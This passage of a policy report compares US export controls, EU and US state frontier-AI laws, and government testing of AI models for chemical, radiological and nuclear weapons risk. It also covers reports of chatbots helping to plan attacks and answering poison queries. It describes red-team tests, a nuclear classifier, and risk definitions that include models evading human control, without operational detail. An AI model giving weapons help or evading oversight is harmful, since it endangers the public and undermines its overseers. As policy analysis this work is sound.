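Commerce might try to stop an American developer before it published a model's weights. The exemption covers only what someone has already made available, so it would not block a letter that arrived before publication. The letter would probably face a First Amendment challenge. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that licensing the export of encryption source code was an unlawful restraint on speech before publication. The court later withdrew the decision to rehear the case, and no final ruling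 followed. A court might not treat weights as speech the way the *Bernstein* judges treated source code, because weights are long lists of numbers that no one can read.

A letter to an American company would also not restrict models that foreign companies publish. Anthropic says other models could find the same flaws as Fable 5, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which generally publishes its models' weights. If a future order concerned help with toxic chemicals, a foreign user cut off from the American model could look for a foreign one with similar knowledge to download and run where no supplier could switch it off.

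## What European and US state AI laws make developers disclose

The European Union's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to developers of the most advanced AI models, whether or not they publish the weights. These newer laws can therefore cover models that anyone can download, which American export controls do not cover. Developers must document how they handle severe risks and give a regulator or the public some information about their test results.

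These laws are "other regulation", so they count against Hare's legal claim. They address her complaint that the work happens out of sight less well, because at almost every step the developer may summarise what it knows or omit part of it.

### Which developers the laws cover

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The developer must test the model, including by attacking its safeguards, and must assess and reduce the risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so independent experts wrote a code of practice. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) calls the code a voluntary tool for showing compliance. A developer that rejects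 the code must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's figure. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

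New York passed a rather different law in December 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed a rewrite on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. The New York State Legislature's rewritten *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law in July, does too.

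| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power in training | Over 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Over 10<sup>26</sup> | Over 10<sup>26</sup> | Over 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Revenue threshold for main duties | None | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Who receives reports | The Commission's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
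| What the public sees | Summaries, where necessary | Risk framework; summary of test results | As in California | As in California, plus a redacted yearly audit |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |

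The fines differ greatly in scale. A developer with $500 million in revenue could be fined up to €15 million in Europe, and the maximum is higher for larger companies because it rises with revenue. California sets a fixed maximum per violation, regardless of the company's size.

In all three states, the main fines apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must report incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but the statutes set no fine for breaking either rule.

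### How the laws define weapons risk

The three state laws define "catastrophic risk" in the same words. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help to someone creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading human control, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

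New York's original law had a higher casualty threshold (100 people) but did not require the help to be expert-level. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment replaced that definition with California's.

The articles of the EU's AI Act define systemic risk broadly, as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and could spread at scale, harming such things as public health, safety or fundamental rights. They do not name any weapon. A recital, part of the introductory text that courts use to interpret the articles, mentions chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The code treats these together as one of four risks that developers must always assess, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The code sets no minimum number of casualties and covers accidents as well as attacks.

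All four laws cover chemical and radiological weapons, though the EU's does so through a recital and a voluntary code. None names conventional explosives, but the state laws do cover dirty bombs as radiological weapons. The state legislatures could easily have included conventional explosives, because the federal criminal law on "weapons of mass destruction" already covers ordinary bombs. Prosecutors used that law against the surviving Boston Marathon bomber.

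The EU's broader definition could cover explosives. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that developers who follow the code must also look for other risks to public safety, such as major accidents. A developer could list help with bombs as one of these risks, and the Commission could ask why if it did not, but the code does not require every developer to assess explosives risks.

Two other differences in wording could matter in practice. The state laws refer to the "creation or release" of a weapon, while the EU recital also mentions acquisition. This matters most for radiological weapons, because it is debatable whether helping someone steal a radioactive source from a hospital counts as helping with "creation". The state laws also require expert-level assistance, whereas the EU test is whether the model lowers the barriers to a weapon. A model could help a novice a great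 deal without matching an expert. In Amazon's study, however, experts rated some of the model-assisted instructions as highly as expert teaching, which would meet the stricter state test.

All three state laws exclude information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes. This wording handles a plan that a model assembles from scattered facts better than the export-law exemption does, because nobody could find that plan elsewhere in a similar form.

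### Would a bomb that kills ten people count?

If someone used a chatbot to help build a conventional bomb that killed ten people, SB 53 would not treat this as a catastrophic risk, for two separate reasons. The bomb is not a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and ten deaths are too few.

More victims alone would not change the result. Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together, so a bomb that killed ten people and seriously injured 41 would pass the casualty threshold by one person, but it would not meet the weapon requirement because it would still be a conventional bomb. The 2025 attacks in Las Vegas and Palm Springs met neither the weapon requirement nor the casualty threshold.

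If the same bomb spread radioactive material, it could count even if nobody died, because the statute treats property damage as an alternative to casualties. Cleaning up a contaminated business district might cost more than $1 billion. The property damage test suits radiological weapons, which may do more economic harm than physical injury.

A bombing might also meet the definition if an AI agent bought the ingredients and carried out the attack without human supervision, because the part about murder could apply. A chatbot that only answers a bomber's questions does not fit that part well.

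The definition covers foreseeable risk, so a developer must assess its model before any attack occurs. If tests show that a model could give expert help with a chemical weapon able to kill hundreds, that already counts as a catastrophic risk. It is less clear whether the developer must report the harm if someone then uses that help and kills only ten people. The developer must report harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", and it could argue that a risk of more than 50 casualties had not materialised. I think that argument is correct on the wording, but the result is odd, because a badly executed chemical attack is the kind of warning a regulator would want.

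The EU's rules on serious incidents have no such threshold. One death can be enough if the model led to it, directly or indirectly. The developer whose chatbot helped the bomber might therefore have to report the attack under these rules, although the code does not name explosives.

### From the test file to the public

Suppose specialists at a large developer find that a new model substantially helps novices plan a chemical attack. Their file contains the test questions, the model's answers, the experts' grades and a conclusion. The company must disclose more or less of that file depending on where it releases the model.

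In California, the developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases the model. The report must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The developer may include this information in its system card. The statute does not specify how detailed the summaries must be or require a separate result for each type of weapon, so a single result covering both chemical and biological weapons would probably comply.

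The developer may redact the report to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It has to describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. It does not have to send that information to anyone, so for a released model the state receives only what the company publishes on its website, unless the Attorney General sues and obtains it.

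When a developer keeps a model for its own use, there is no release to trigger a public report. The developer must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The office must limit access to staff who need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. A test of whether the model would help an outside attacker may not belong in these summaries, since outsiders cannot use an unreleased model.

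New York takes almost the same approach as California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the frameworks and transparency reports in the two states identical, but the texts differ slightly. California's framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, while New York's must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it. New York's office must also agree to any alternative schedule for the internal-use summaries, and it may pass them to other government bodies. More importantly, the office can make rules requiring further reports, so it could ask for fuller weapons results without a new statute.

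From 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, who can read the developer's file. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the state as the first to require this. California had earlier considered yearly audits starting in 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis of a draft of SB 53, but the final law does not require them.

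The Illinois auditor may see unredacted versions of everything the developer published, and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer may require the auditor to read it on the premises and take no notes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor's task is to check whether the developer followed the law and its own framework, not to judge how dangerous the model is.

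The developer then publishes a summary of the audit and a redacted copy of the auditor's report, and sends the redacted copy to the state. Even if the state asks to see the report, the developer may keep the permitted redactions. A private auditor in Illinois can therefore know more about a developer's weapons-related tests than the state does.

The EU's regulator receives much more information. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that developers who sign the code must send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before they put a model on the market. The report covers how they identified, analysed and reduced each systemic risk, and it should generally reach the AI Office unredacted. The code also provides for independent external evaluators, according to the entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Developers are asked to publish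 a summary of the report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive details. Officials must keep confidential information secret.

If an American developer's report contained unpublished technical details about making a listed chemical, sending it to Brussels might be an export that needed a licence.

None of the four laws provides for sending test results to the OPCW. The state agencies that receive the results are not equally qualified to interpret them. California's emergency office mainly plans for disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires, and New York's department supervises banks and insurers. Illinois's agency is better qualified to interpret results on radiological weapons because it also licenses radioactive material in the state.

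### Reporting incidents

The state laws separately require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". California gives a developer 15 days after it discovers an incident, while New York and Illinois give it 72 hours once it has good reason to believe one has happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

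The list of reportable incidents is short, and most of them count only if someone has already been hurt. A company does not have to report the theft of a model's weights until the theft results in death or bodily injury. This is a serious weakness, because stolen weights would be useful to a weapons programme. The company might well tell the FBI anyway, but these laws would not require it to.

For 11 months, Anthropic had no biological weapons filters on its contractors' conversations. This would not have been a reportable incident either, because no harm is known to have resulted. The company could still be fined for a lapse like this if the lapse violated the framework that California requires it to publish and follow.

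EU deadlines for reporting an incident depend on the harm. According to BCLP, developers have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The code allows ten days for a death. Because a breach can be reportable before anyone is hurt, the EU rules come closer to covering stolen model weights.

The public will see only summaries of incidents reported under US state laws. California, New York and Illinois all exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California must publish anonymised, aggregated reports every year from 1 January 2027. New York's reports begin in 2028 and Illinois's by 2029. A reader might learn that a weapons-related incident occurred but not which model was involved.

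### Protection for staff who speak out

California protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, a description that fits the weapons specialists well. A frontier developer may not punish these employees for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. It also may not use a contract to stop them from doing so.

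A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report. If an employee sues and shows that speaking out contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

For these employees, California's definition of catastrophic risk also includes smaller general-purpose models, so a specialist at a frontier developer can report a dangerous model that falls below the computing threshold. The protection does not extend to the contractors that developers also use to test their models, and it does not cover reports to a journalist or the OPCW. A specialist worried only about conventional explosives would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations.

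Illinois has similar rules and also amended its general Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who reports a breach of the AI law. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labour law already protects workers, including some contractors, who report a serious danger to public health or safety. The EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It also protects contractors and, in limited circumstances, people who go to the press.

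### Military and national security uses

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private company. It therefore still covers a chatbot on sale to the public, even if a defence ministry also subscribes to it, but not a system built only for an army's chemical or radiological programme. As with the Council of Europe's convention, limits on such a programme have to come from other law.

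The state laws have a similar effect because they exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from catastrophic risk. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. States have little power to regulate the Pentagon anyway, but the contract clause could relieve a private developer of some of its duties if a federal agency hired it to test or adapt a model.

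### Who signed the code, and what the Commission can do

By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, the one relevant to weapons. No leading Chinese developer was on the list. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta had declined to sign and that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

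Although Meta refused to sign the code, the Act still requires it to assess and reduce the risk from any model with systemic risk that it offers in Europe. But Meta has not accepted the code's list of risks or its commitment to send a report before release, so the Commission may have to argue from the Act's broad definition of systemic risk that a radiological test was necessary.

The duties on these models began on 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 by demanding information, getting access to models and ordering recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also impose fines. Outsiders cannot easily tell how far it has used these powers, because it can start with a request to a developer and does not have to announce it. A recall would be difficult to keep quiet, but a private exchange about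 a chemical weapons test might never become public.

### Is publishing a policy enough?

Developers have good reason to keep weapons-related test results confidential, because the details could help an attacker and would show competitors how the company tests its products. Regulators also have reason to promise confidentiality, because a company that fears leaks will write as little as the law allows. California's legislature accepted much of this reasoning and found that disclosure by the state of incident reports, internal-use assessments and employees' reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

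Sofi replies that publishing a risk framework is very different from disclosing weapons tests to an outside body with real authority. He understates what the state laws require, since a large developer must also publish a summary of its results and breaks the law if that summary is materially misleading. But his main point holds, because only the EU among these governments is routinely entitled to a full account of a released model's weapons tests.

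The safety argument justifies blacking out parts of a public web page, but not limiting officials with a duty of secrecy to what the public sees. A defender of the state laws could answer that an emergency management office may lack the chemists to interpret the file or the security to protect it, and that every extra copy increases the risk of theft. That is a fair objection to sending the file to three state capitals, but it also supports sending it to one expert body, which is roughly what Sofi wants. Illinois's rule that an auditor may have to read the material on the company's premises is a sensible compromise, though it would be more useful if the auditor also had to judge the weapons tests.

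The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 doesn't oblige developers to reduce the catastrophic risks they identify. This is slightly too strong, because a developer must publish its approach to mitigation and then follow it. But the developer writes that standard itself, and the state can punish it more easily for breaking a strict promise than for making a weak one. A developer can also lawfully drop a promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires developers to reduce systemic risk whatever their policies promise.

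### Could federal law override the state laws?

Federal officials have tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order against such laws. The order cannot itself repeal them, but it told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court and asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override many of them.

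Congress does not appear to have passed such a law as of December 2026. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act in July, he said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling because "many are captive to special interests", the Springfield Business Journal reported. SB 53 remains in force, and the New York and Illinois laws are due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

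A federal law could improve on the state laws by covering explosives or by sending full results to an agency with weapons expertise. It could also copy SB 53 and forbid states to go further, which would end Illinois's audits before the first one took place. California and New York may let developers comply by following federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as their own. Illinois will accept federal rules in place of its own only if they also require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

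## Government tests of AI models behind closed doors

Congress has not required developers to let federal agencies test their models for weapons knowledge. Federal agencies and the British government test them by agreement with the companies, mostly in private. One of the earliest agreements concerns nuclear weapons, which are outside the scope of this report, but it shows what a government can add to a company's own tests and how little of that work is made public.

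### Anthropic and the nuclear agency

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear warheads, began testing Claude in April 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA experts tried to get Claude 3 Sonnet to reveal dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first time a frontier model had been used in a top secret environment. The pilot then moved on to the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025.

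After a year of these tests, the NNSA and Anthropic started building a filter, according to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*. The NNSA listed signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a security classification level that Anthropic's team could use, and Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.

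Checking the classifier was harder, because the NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore invented test prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, Anthropic made adjustments, and they repeated the process.

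Anthropic announced the result on 21 August 2025, and Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported 96 per cent accuracy. The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. These figures are consistent only if nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, which leaves about 80 harmless ones. With a sample that small, a classifier that wrongly flagged 3 per cent of harmless conversations would still flag none of them about one time in eleven.

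False alarms matter more in real use, where almost everyone asking about nuclear matters is harmless. If one such conversation in a thousand were dangerous, a classifier that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others would raise about ten false alarms for every dangerous one.

Anthropic got false alarms when it ran the classifier on part of Claude's traffic. Events in the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of their conversations until a second tool, which reviews flagged conversations together, identified the subject as current affairs. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic says the classifier works well on real conversations but gives no detection rate for them, which would be hard to calculate without knowing what the classifier had missed.

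Anthropic's account includes neither the NNSA's list nor any findings from the year of testing, so outsiders cannot tell whether Claude ever came close to revealing a secret. Other developers may learn more, since Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* says the company will share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. No law required Anthropic to enter the partnership, and its competitors have no legal obligation to do the same.

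### Information that is secret from its creation

The Atomic Energy Act would have made it hard for Anthropic to do this work alone. Ordinary American secrecy rules cover only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, treats all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons as "Restricted Data" unless the government declassifies it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because no official has to classify it first. The government interprets the rule as covering even someone who works out a design at home from library books.

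In 1979 the government relied on that reading to sue *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer said he had used only unclassified sources. A federal judge temporarily barred publication, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether the rule violates the First Amendment.

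The rule makes it difficult and legally risky for AI developers to test what their models know about nuclear weapons. Writing such a test requires knowing the right answers, and people who know them cannot share them with colleagues who lack clearance. If a model assembled a working design from public facts, its answer might immediately be Restricted Data, and the employee reading it might not realise. The serious criminal penalties apply only to people who intend to harm the United States or help a foreign nation, or who have reason to believe that disclosure will do so. An honest tester is therefore unlikely to go to prison, but few companies would want to rely on that when setting up a testing programme.

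Whether the Act covers dirty bombs is debatable. It defines an atomic weapon as a device that uses atomic energy, which includes energy from "nuclear transformation". Radioactive decay transforms a nucleus, so a lawyer could argue that a dirty bomb qualifies under a literal reading. That reading would probably have little practical effect, because nobody can make decades of published work on caesium and cobalt secret again. A separate section of the Act lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission protect details of how licensees guard large enough quantities of radioactive material. That could cover a hospital's security plan, but not general advice about radiation.

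Anthropic describes its classifier as a tool for nuclear weapons and does not claim that it detects plans for dirty bombs. It might miss them, since a question about a radiotherapy source can sound like a question about medicine. The NNSA could help, because it also runs the federal programme that helps hospitals secure or replace dangerous sources. Amazon's researchers confirmed that a model improved people's plans for radiological weapons, so extending the classifier to these weapons looks like an obvious next step.

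Chemical weapons and explosives have no equivalent of Restricted Data. The government can classify its own research on nerve agents, and under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 it can order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret. Otherwise, a chemist at a private company who discovers a new poison may discuss it within the limits of export and criminal law. Anthropic could therefore hire a chemical weapons specialist and write its own tests without anyone's permission. This makes testing easier, but it also means that no agency has to take part.

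### What the other arrangements cover

Government involvement in chemical testing rests on a looser set of agreements and promises. None of them names home-made explosives.

| Arrangement | Binding on developers? | Which of the three weapons | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA and Anthropic, from 2024 | No | None; nuclear weapons only | Method and accuracy of the classifier |
| CAISI agreements, from 2024 | No duty to sign | Chemical; radiological through a federal task force | Selected findings |
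| UK AI Security Institute, from 2023 | No | Chemical, alongside biological | General trends and some reports |
| Executive order, 2 June 2026 | No | None; hacking only | The order, but not the review framework |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | No | Chemical | The accord, but no duty to publish audits |

In autumn 2026 the Trump administration renamed CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but most people still know it as CAISI. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

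In 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the center to focus on demonstrable risks, such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The center's predecessor set up a task force with the Energy Department and other agencies in 2024 whose remit includes radiological security, but no radiological results seem to have been published.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency on testing. The public may therefore hear about the tests from the company. For example, during a dispute over the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic itself reported that CAISI's researchers had a high opinion of them.

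CAISI's chemistry work became more visible on 28 October 2026, when the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 questions. The government chose the subject, and *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) says that federal experts helped decide its scope. The questions are realistic requests, in areas such as molecular design and synthesis, that could serve either honest research or harm. Scale tested roughly 30 models on them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the models were right about half the time and the best model about two-thirds of the time.

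More worryingly, models usually answered even when they identified a question as one that might be dangerous. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. A correct answer to an ambiguous chemistry question is much less than an attacker would need to make a weapon, however, so DualChem is better evidence about refusals than about how much a model would help an attacker.

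Scale published its findings but withheld the test data. It may also have a conflict of interest, because Meta, which develops AI models, bought 49 per cent of the company in 2025.

### The British institute

The UK founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It has tested AI models' knowledge of chemistry and biology from early on. In May 2024 it reported that five models had answered more than 600 questions written by experts, and that several did about as well as people with doctoral training. The institute kept the questions private and did not name the models. It also reported the chemistry and biology results together, so readers could not tell how the models did on chemistry alone.

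Later that year the British and American institutes jointly tested a Claude model and OpenAI's o1 before release. They named both models and published reports, but the reports covered biological abilities, not chemical ones. Both institutes' risk teams nonetheless treat a major AI-assisted chemical attack as a credible concern, according to *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*.

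The institute depends on developers' cooperation because no British statute requires them to provide a model for testing. A company that disliked the institute's findings could stop giving it access.

### The June order and its unpublished framework

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a more formal system, but for testing hacking ability. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

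A model with exceptional knowledge of nerve agents but little hacking ability would not qualify. The order also states that it creates no authority for compulsory licensing. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn everything the government found about its model.

The Congressional Research Service also warns that major developers may decline to take part, that the criteria may be too narrow, and that 30 days may be too short to find the danger. It adds that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target. Developers might feel pressure to take part, however, since Commerce sent Anthropic its export letter ten days after the order.

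In August the White House decided not to publish its framework for evaluating AI models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller developers were also unhappy.

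### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that Mascellino (2026) describes as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign. Each company promises internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports.

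Unlike the June order, the accord mentions chemical weapons, though only loosely. According to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the companies will monitor their models in "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". The word "like" means the monitoring could also cover dirty bombs and explosives, but the accord doesn't require companies to include either.

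The auditors could be a real improvement, depending on who they are and what they check. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. The auditors are to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak controls could pass if those controls worked as designed, much as it could under the Illinois audit law. None of the four commitments requires the auditor's findings to be published or sent to the government. The signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later.

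### What secrecy protects

The usual reason for keeping weapons tests private is that the details could help an attacker. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, gives another reason. Models can learn a widely circulated test, and their scores then no longer mean much.

When a government keeps the details of its AI tests secret, outsiders have to take the results on trust, and sometimes the developer does too. Investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, got four chatbots to help plan attacks. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* says the office withheld its prompts and methods from the published report. Anthropic asked for more detail to reproduce the results and perhaps improve its safeguards, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. OpenAI wanted to know where details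 in the plans had come from, since the investigators had also used outside sources and their own experience.

Testers have good reason to withhold dangerous prompts from the public, but less reason to withhold them from a developer who would receive them in confidence, since only the developer can fix the fault.

The unpublished White House framework contains rules as well as tests. In September, 28 organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked Trump to release it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) says the government may need to withhold some portions but must publish the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The signatories also fear that rules known only to the largest companies will favour those companies over smaller and open-source developers.

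The coalition has the better argument. Officials could justify blacking out a precise threshold for hacking ability, because it might reveal what the National Security Agency knows about attacks. That reason does not justify hiding who reviews a model, how a developer can object, or whether anyone checks for chemical weapons, since this information would not help anyone carry out a chemical attack.

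### Checking without publishing everything

One compromise is to let people with security clearances read the whole file and publish a verdict. The nuclear partnership came close to this. NNSA staff who knew the secrets confirmed the classifier's results, and Anthropic published the figures. But the NNSA had also helped design the classifier, so it was partly checking its own work. A cleared auditor who had no part in the design would be more convincing. For chemical tests that contain no government secrets, a strict confidentiality contract would be enough, without a clearance. The accord's auditors could do this if the companies let them judge the danger as well as check the paperwork.

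Legislatures can also commission tests. GAO's investigators chose the chatbots and worked undercover, so no company could prepare for the tests. They also tested whether the chatbots would help with explosives, which the arrangements in the table don't cover. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's technology audits, told Cybernews that there had been "rigorous internal debate" about whether to release the work (*Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*). The published version omits the most dangerous material, but Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the audit, still found grounds in it to plan a hearing.

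GAO agreed with Anthropic that the audit's tests reflected a single point in time, involved too few trials for statistical significance and could not support comparisons between chatbots. An occasional audit can show that safeguards fail, but it cannot replace regular testing.

Researchers can also publish their method while withholding the hazardous content. In Amazon's study, Gupta and colleagues set out in advance who could take part, which stages of an attack a plan had to cover and what would count as a material improvement. Separate panels scored the science and the practical side of each plan. Readers can judge from this whether the comparison was fair without seeing the plans. Fixing the criteria beforehand also makes it harder for a company to change them after seeing the results. Readers must still trust that the researchers reported the scores honestly, which an auditor could help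 verify.

### How the OPCW keeps companies' secrets

When governments were negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, chemical companies similarly feared that inspectors would pass their trade secrets to competitors. So the negotiators added a Confidentiality Annex, which limits the OPCW to the minimum information it needs for its work. The organisation sorts confidential data into three grades, the strictest of which is "OPCW Highly Protected". Its staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and a special commission can hear disputes between a member state and the OPCW over alleged breaches of confidentiality.

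Under the Annex, member states routinely receive the data they need to be assured that other members are complying, while the public sees mainly totals and general reports. Governments that distrust one another can therefore check the same declarations rather than rely on the OPCW's judgment alone. CAISI's agreements have no comparable arrangement. The test results go to the company and the American government, and other governments have no right to see them, even if their citizens use the same chatbot.

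AI developers could not adopt the OPCW's inspection system unchanged. An inspector at a chemical plant mostly needs to know what the plant makes and how much, and can often confirm this without learning the company's most valuable methods. In a weapons test of an AI model, an inspector has to examine the dangerous details. Sending those details to the OPCW's 193 member governments would be reckless, because some of them may want chemical weapons. A similar body for AI tests would have to tell its members how each test was done and what it concluded, but let only a few inspectors read the model's answers.

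## Dangerous queries and the duty to report them

Government tests show what a model might tell an attacker, but only the developer has a full record of what users ask. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) describes a Wall Street Journal report of 25 July 2026 that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI upgraded it in the summer of 2025. Some had received detailed answers. OpenAI banned the users but did not tell the police.

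### What the Journal's account rests on

According to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026), OpenAI told the Journal that most of the queries concerned poisons. A poison meant to kill someone can be a chemical weapon under the Convention, so the investigation is about chemistry as well as biology.

The most alarming details come from people the Journal did not name, including current and former employees of AI companies. People "familiar with the matter" said experts in biology and terrorism had reviewed the exchanges and found some answers "deadly accurate". Unnamed people also told the Journal that OpenAI had not contacted the police, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. OpenAI's published replies, however, do not dispute that claim.

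The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds the Journal's claim that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in autumn 2025 although employees kept finding problematic answers. The Journal also reported that executives told staff the models should not refuse too often, because refusals would block health researchers.

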